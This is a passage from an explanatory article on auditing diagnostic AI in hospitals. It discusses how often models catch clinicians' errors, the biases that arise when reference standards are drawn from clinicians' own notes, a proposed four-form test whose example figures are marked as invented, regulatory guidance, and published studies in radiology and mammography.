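The hospital should then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, since the first round measures only the errors the model could catch. *Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment* found only a small difference in practice. Radiologists chose the best scanning protocol in 736 of 800 cases without the model and in 741 with it. They correctly overruled a wrong recommendation in 36 cases, but chose the wrong protocol in 18 cases where the model had been right.

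A single audit does not stay valid, because a new version of a model may be more accurate overall while a larger share of its remaining errors falls on the cases clinicians also get wrong. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift and want a new audit after every material version change. That will be hard where vendors update their models often.

The framework is conceptual, and Amoei and colleagues have not yet tried it in a hospital.

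### When the reference standard comes from the same note

Giving the model "the same information", as the audit instructs, is harder in a clinic than with written cases. The breathless woman's doctor saw her in person, but the model has only his note. If an evaluator then uses that note to decide the correct diagnosis, all three may answer "heart failure", and the audit will record both the doctor and the model as right even if the diagnosis is wrong.

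Suppose this happened in 20 of the 845 cases that the example counts as correct. The true number of shared errors would be 35 instead of 15, and the true catch rate would be 70% (80 of 115) instead of 84%. Shared errors would be 3.2 times as common as expected if the errors were independent. Adding more cases of the same kind would make the 84% figure more precise without correcting it.

A reference standard taken from the doctor's note can even mark the model wrong for catching the doctor's error. If the model suggested an embolism because the woman's oxygen was too low for her otherwise mild findings, an evaluator who accepted the doctor's account would record an error for the model and none for the doctor.

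Notes can lead an AI and human readers into the same errors even when the evaluator gets the answer right. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, a model and two human readers worked from the same consultation notes. In four of the eight cases where the model failed, at least one reader was also wrong. Given the readers' overall accuracy, we would expect about one such overlap if the errors were unrelated. The researchers attribute the severity of the model's failures partly to the notes, some of which described several tumours or a treatment plan that was still changing.

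### Finding out what was really wrong

A hospital can wait to see what happens to the patient, as Ly and colleagues did when they counted embolisms found up to 30 days later. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, waited eight weeks. Google's chatbot, AMIE, interviewed patients at a Boston clinic before urgent care appointments. Three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions then read each patient's records, including any new test results and specialists' notes, and decided on a final diagnosis.

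AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients, but a diagnostic test had confirmed that diagnosis for only 46 of the 98. Many urgent complaints go away untreated, and in those cases the final diagnosis was the clinician's presumption, which Brodeur and colleagues call a less robust standard. AMIE tended to do better on the 52 unconfirmed diagnoses. These may have been easier cases, but the clinicians had also received AMIE's list before the appointment, and those who had read it thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57% of cases. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses used to mark it. An audit can prevent this by hiding the model's output from the treating clinicians until they have finished.

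Judging readers by later outcomes can also mean blaming them for missing something nobody could have seen. Breast screening programmes record interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. In Norway, according to *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, an AI system gave its highest risk score to 93% of 949 cancers found at screening but only 40% of 305 interval cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that another system marked the right place in only 3 of 18 interval cancers. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only missed cancers that a panel had judged visible. A clot found a month after the breathless woman's visit may likewise have formed after she went home.

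Laboratory tests give a quicker answer, but only if patients are chosen for testing regardless of what their doctor suspects. In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues didn't rely on the health workers' test orders, and a hospital could similarly test a random sample of its breathless patients for clots. Some would then need a scan their doctor hadn't thought necessary, so the hospital would have to weigh the value of the audit against the cost and risk to those patients.

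A second clinician can examine the patient without reading the first note. This would probably reveal a swollen calf that the first doctor had misjudged. It is less reliable for conditions that show few signs, and in Kano the second examiner failed to order the relevant test about as often as the first.

A recording can show whether a note describes what happened. In the emergency department study, *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, researchers compared physicians' notes with audio and observers' checklists. Excluding entries that nobody could check by watching, they could confirm 38.5% of the body systems that physicians said they had asked about and 53.2% of those they said they had examined. In 97 of 177 notes, the physician had used a blanket statement that all other systems were negative, which records a "no" even for questions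 the physician never asked.

The examinations that observers couldn't confirm were mostly of parts of the body that seemed less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with chest pain or breathlessness, observers couldn't confirm 4 of 38 recorded examinations of the heart and lungs, compared with 22 of 26 of the ears, nose and throat. This is reassuring only if the doctor is right about which parts of the body matter. A doctor who suspects heart failure may listen carefully to the lungs and use standard text for everything else.

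The physicians in that study believed the researchers were timing their work, and three of the original 12 withdrew when they learned the real purpose. Staff may write better notes than usual if a hospital announces an audit, but they may lose trust in the hospital if it conceals one. A more basic limit of recordings is that they can show that the doctor looked at the woman's legs but not what he should have found there.

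### The same case in four forms

Even a sound audit won't show why the model missed an error. The model may have lacked the facts, or the doctor's opinion may have swayed its answer, and the remedies are different. A hospital could tell these causes apart by giving the model several versions of each case. The test proposed below combines published designs. Lopez and colleagues changed only the clinician's opinion, while Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's findings but kept the diagnosis and plan.

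The hospital would start with cases that its clinicians got wrong, according to a reference standard that doesn't depend on their notes. It would ask the same open question about every form, such as "What could explain this?", in a fresh session each time. Here are invented results for 100 such cases:

| What the model receives | Cases it gets right |
|---|---|
| Raw record: vital signs, test results, nurses' observations and a transcript of the visit | 80 |
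| Clinician's summary, with the diagnosis removed | 55 |
| The same summary with the clinician's wrong diagnosis | 40 |
| The same summary with the correct diagnosis | 95 |

In this example, the catch rate falls by 25 percentage points when the clinician's summary replaces the raw record, and by another 15 when his diagnosis is added. Hiding the diagnosis from the model would recover at most 15 points. The hospital would have to give the model more than the summary to recover the other 25.

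The 95 in the last row helps show how far the model copies clinicians, though it isn't a catch rate. A model that ignored clinicians completely would score 55 in all three summary conditions, while one that only copied them would score 0 in the second and 100 in the third.

The hospital also needs cases that its clinicians got right, or a model that flags everything will look excellent. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) offers a way to score both kinds of case. It tested 15 models on pairs of notes, one with an error and one with the error corrected, and counted a pair only if the model judged both correctly. A model that flags every note finds all the errors but scores zero on this measure. Some models tended to give the same verdict on both notes. When they flagged both, they had usually located the faulty sentence in the note with the error,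 so finding the right passage didn't mean they could tell a mistake from its correction. For the breathless woman, a matching case would be a patient with similar complaints who does have a heart failure exacerbation.

Deleting "heart failure" from the diagnosis field achieves little if the summary still lists an order for a diuretic, which suggests the same diagnosis. The triage entry is also an opinion, so it shouldn't be in the raw record. Raw records are long and disorganised, and a model may do badly with one for that reason alone, which would hide the harm done by the summary. A clinic with an error rate of 10% would have to judge about 1,000 cases to find 100 errors. But because every case appears in every form, variation in difficulty between cases has less effect on the comparison between forms.

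### What regulators ask for

The FDA's January 2026 guidance includes recommendations for developers who want their decision support software to stay outside device regulation. Besides the instructions and alerts about inputs, it recommends that they state what quality the inputs must have and describe the results of their validation studies. It also suggests basing recommendations on "inputs that do not omit material information". A developer can put that requirement in a manual, but can't know whether a doctor has skipped part of an examination, such as comparing the patient's calves.

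These recommendations are not binding, and they do not include measuring how often the software is wrong on the same cases as its users. They do include using independent development and validation datasets, which means testing the software on different data from those used to build it. That test does not show whether the software's errors are independent of a clinician's.

Software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can qualify for this lighter treatment. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. An AI that checked the breathless woman's diagnosis in an emergency department might therefore still count as a device. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on designing, deploying and maintaining AI in devices, and its agenda still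 listed the final version as a topic to come in early 2026.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, recommends that independent third parties audit these models after large-scale release and publish the results. The audits should cover data protection and human rights. A hospital could add the four counts to such an audit, but Amoei and colleagues know of no current reporting standard for clinical AI that requires them. They also observe that official guidance regularly calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it is working.

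### What hospitals have published

Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital or clinic that has published the four counts for its own cases, with unaided clinicians and a fixed LLM. Penda has some of the data needed, because AI Consult ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group. But its alerts show whether the model flagged a problem, not what it would have diagnosed, and the physicians who graded the visits worked from the clinicians' notes.

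*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared physicians with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases, counting a group as right if more than half of its answers were. Before the senior physicians had the model's help, they and the model were both right on 23 cases, only the model was right on 13, only the physicians were right on none, and both were wrong on four. The model therefore caught 13 of the physicians' 17 errors (76%), while its accuracy on all the cases was 90%. Forty cases of rare disease can't predict what would happen in a clinic, but these four counts are enough to show how often the model was right when the physicians were wrong.

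The largest relevant deployment uses images. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI viewer. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the viewer. The radiologist read each scan first, and if the radiologist judged it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have found some of those cancers without the alert.

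The AI also labelled some scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, and radiologists still found 20 cancers among them, or 13 per 100,000 scans. In the comparison group, where the AI ran but radiologists couldn't see the label, they found 23 per 100,000. The radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap is consistent with the label sometimes leading radiologists to miss a cancer they would otherwise have noticed. This is a good reason to collect the first set of answers with the AI hidden.

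These figures cover cancers that either the radiologist or the AI had missed at first. If both judged a scan normal, the woman had no biopsy, and any cancer would be found only when it caused symptoms or appeared at a later screening. Eisemann and colleagues' results don't include a count of those cancers, so the number of shared errors is unknown even in this very large study.
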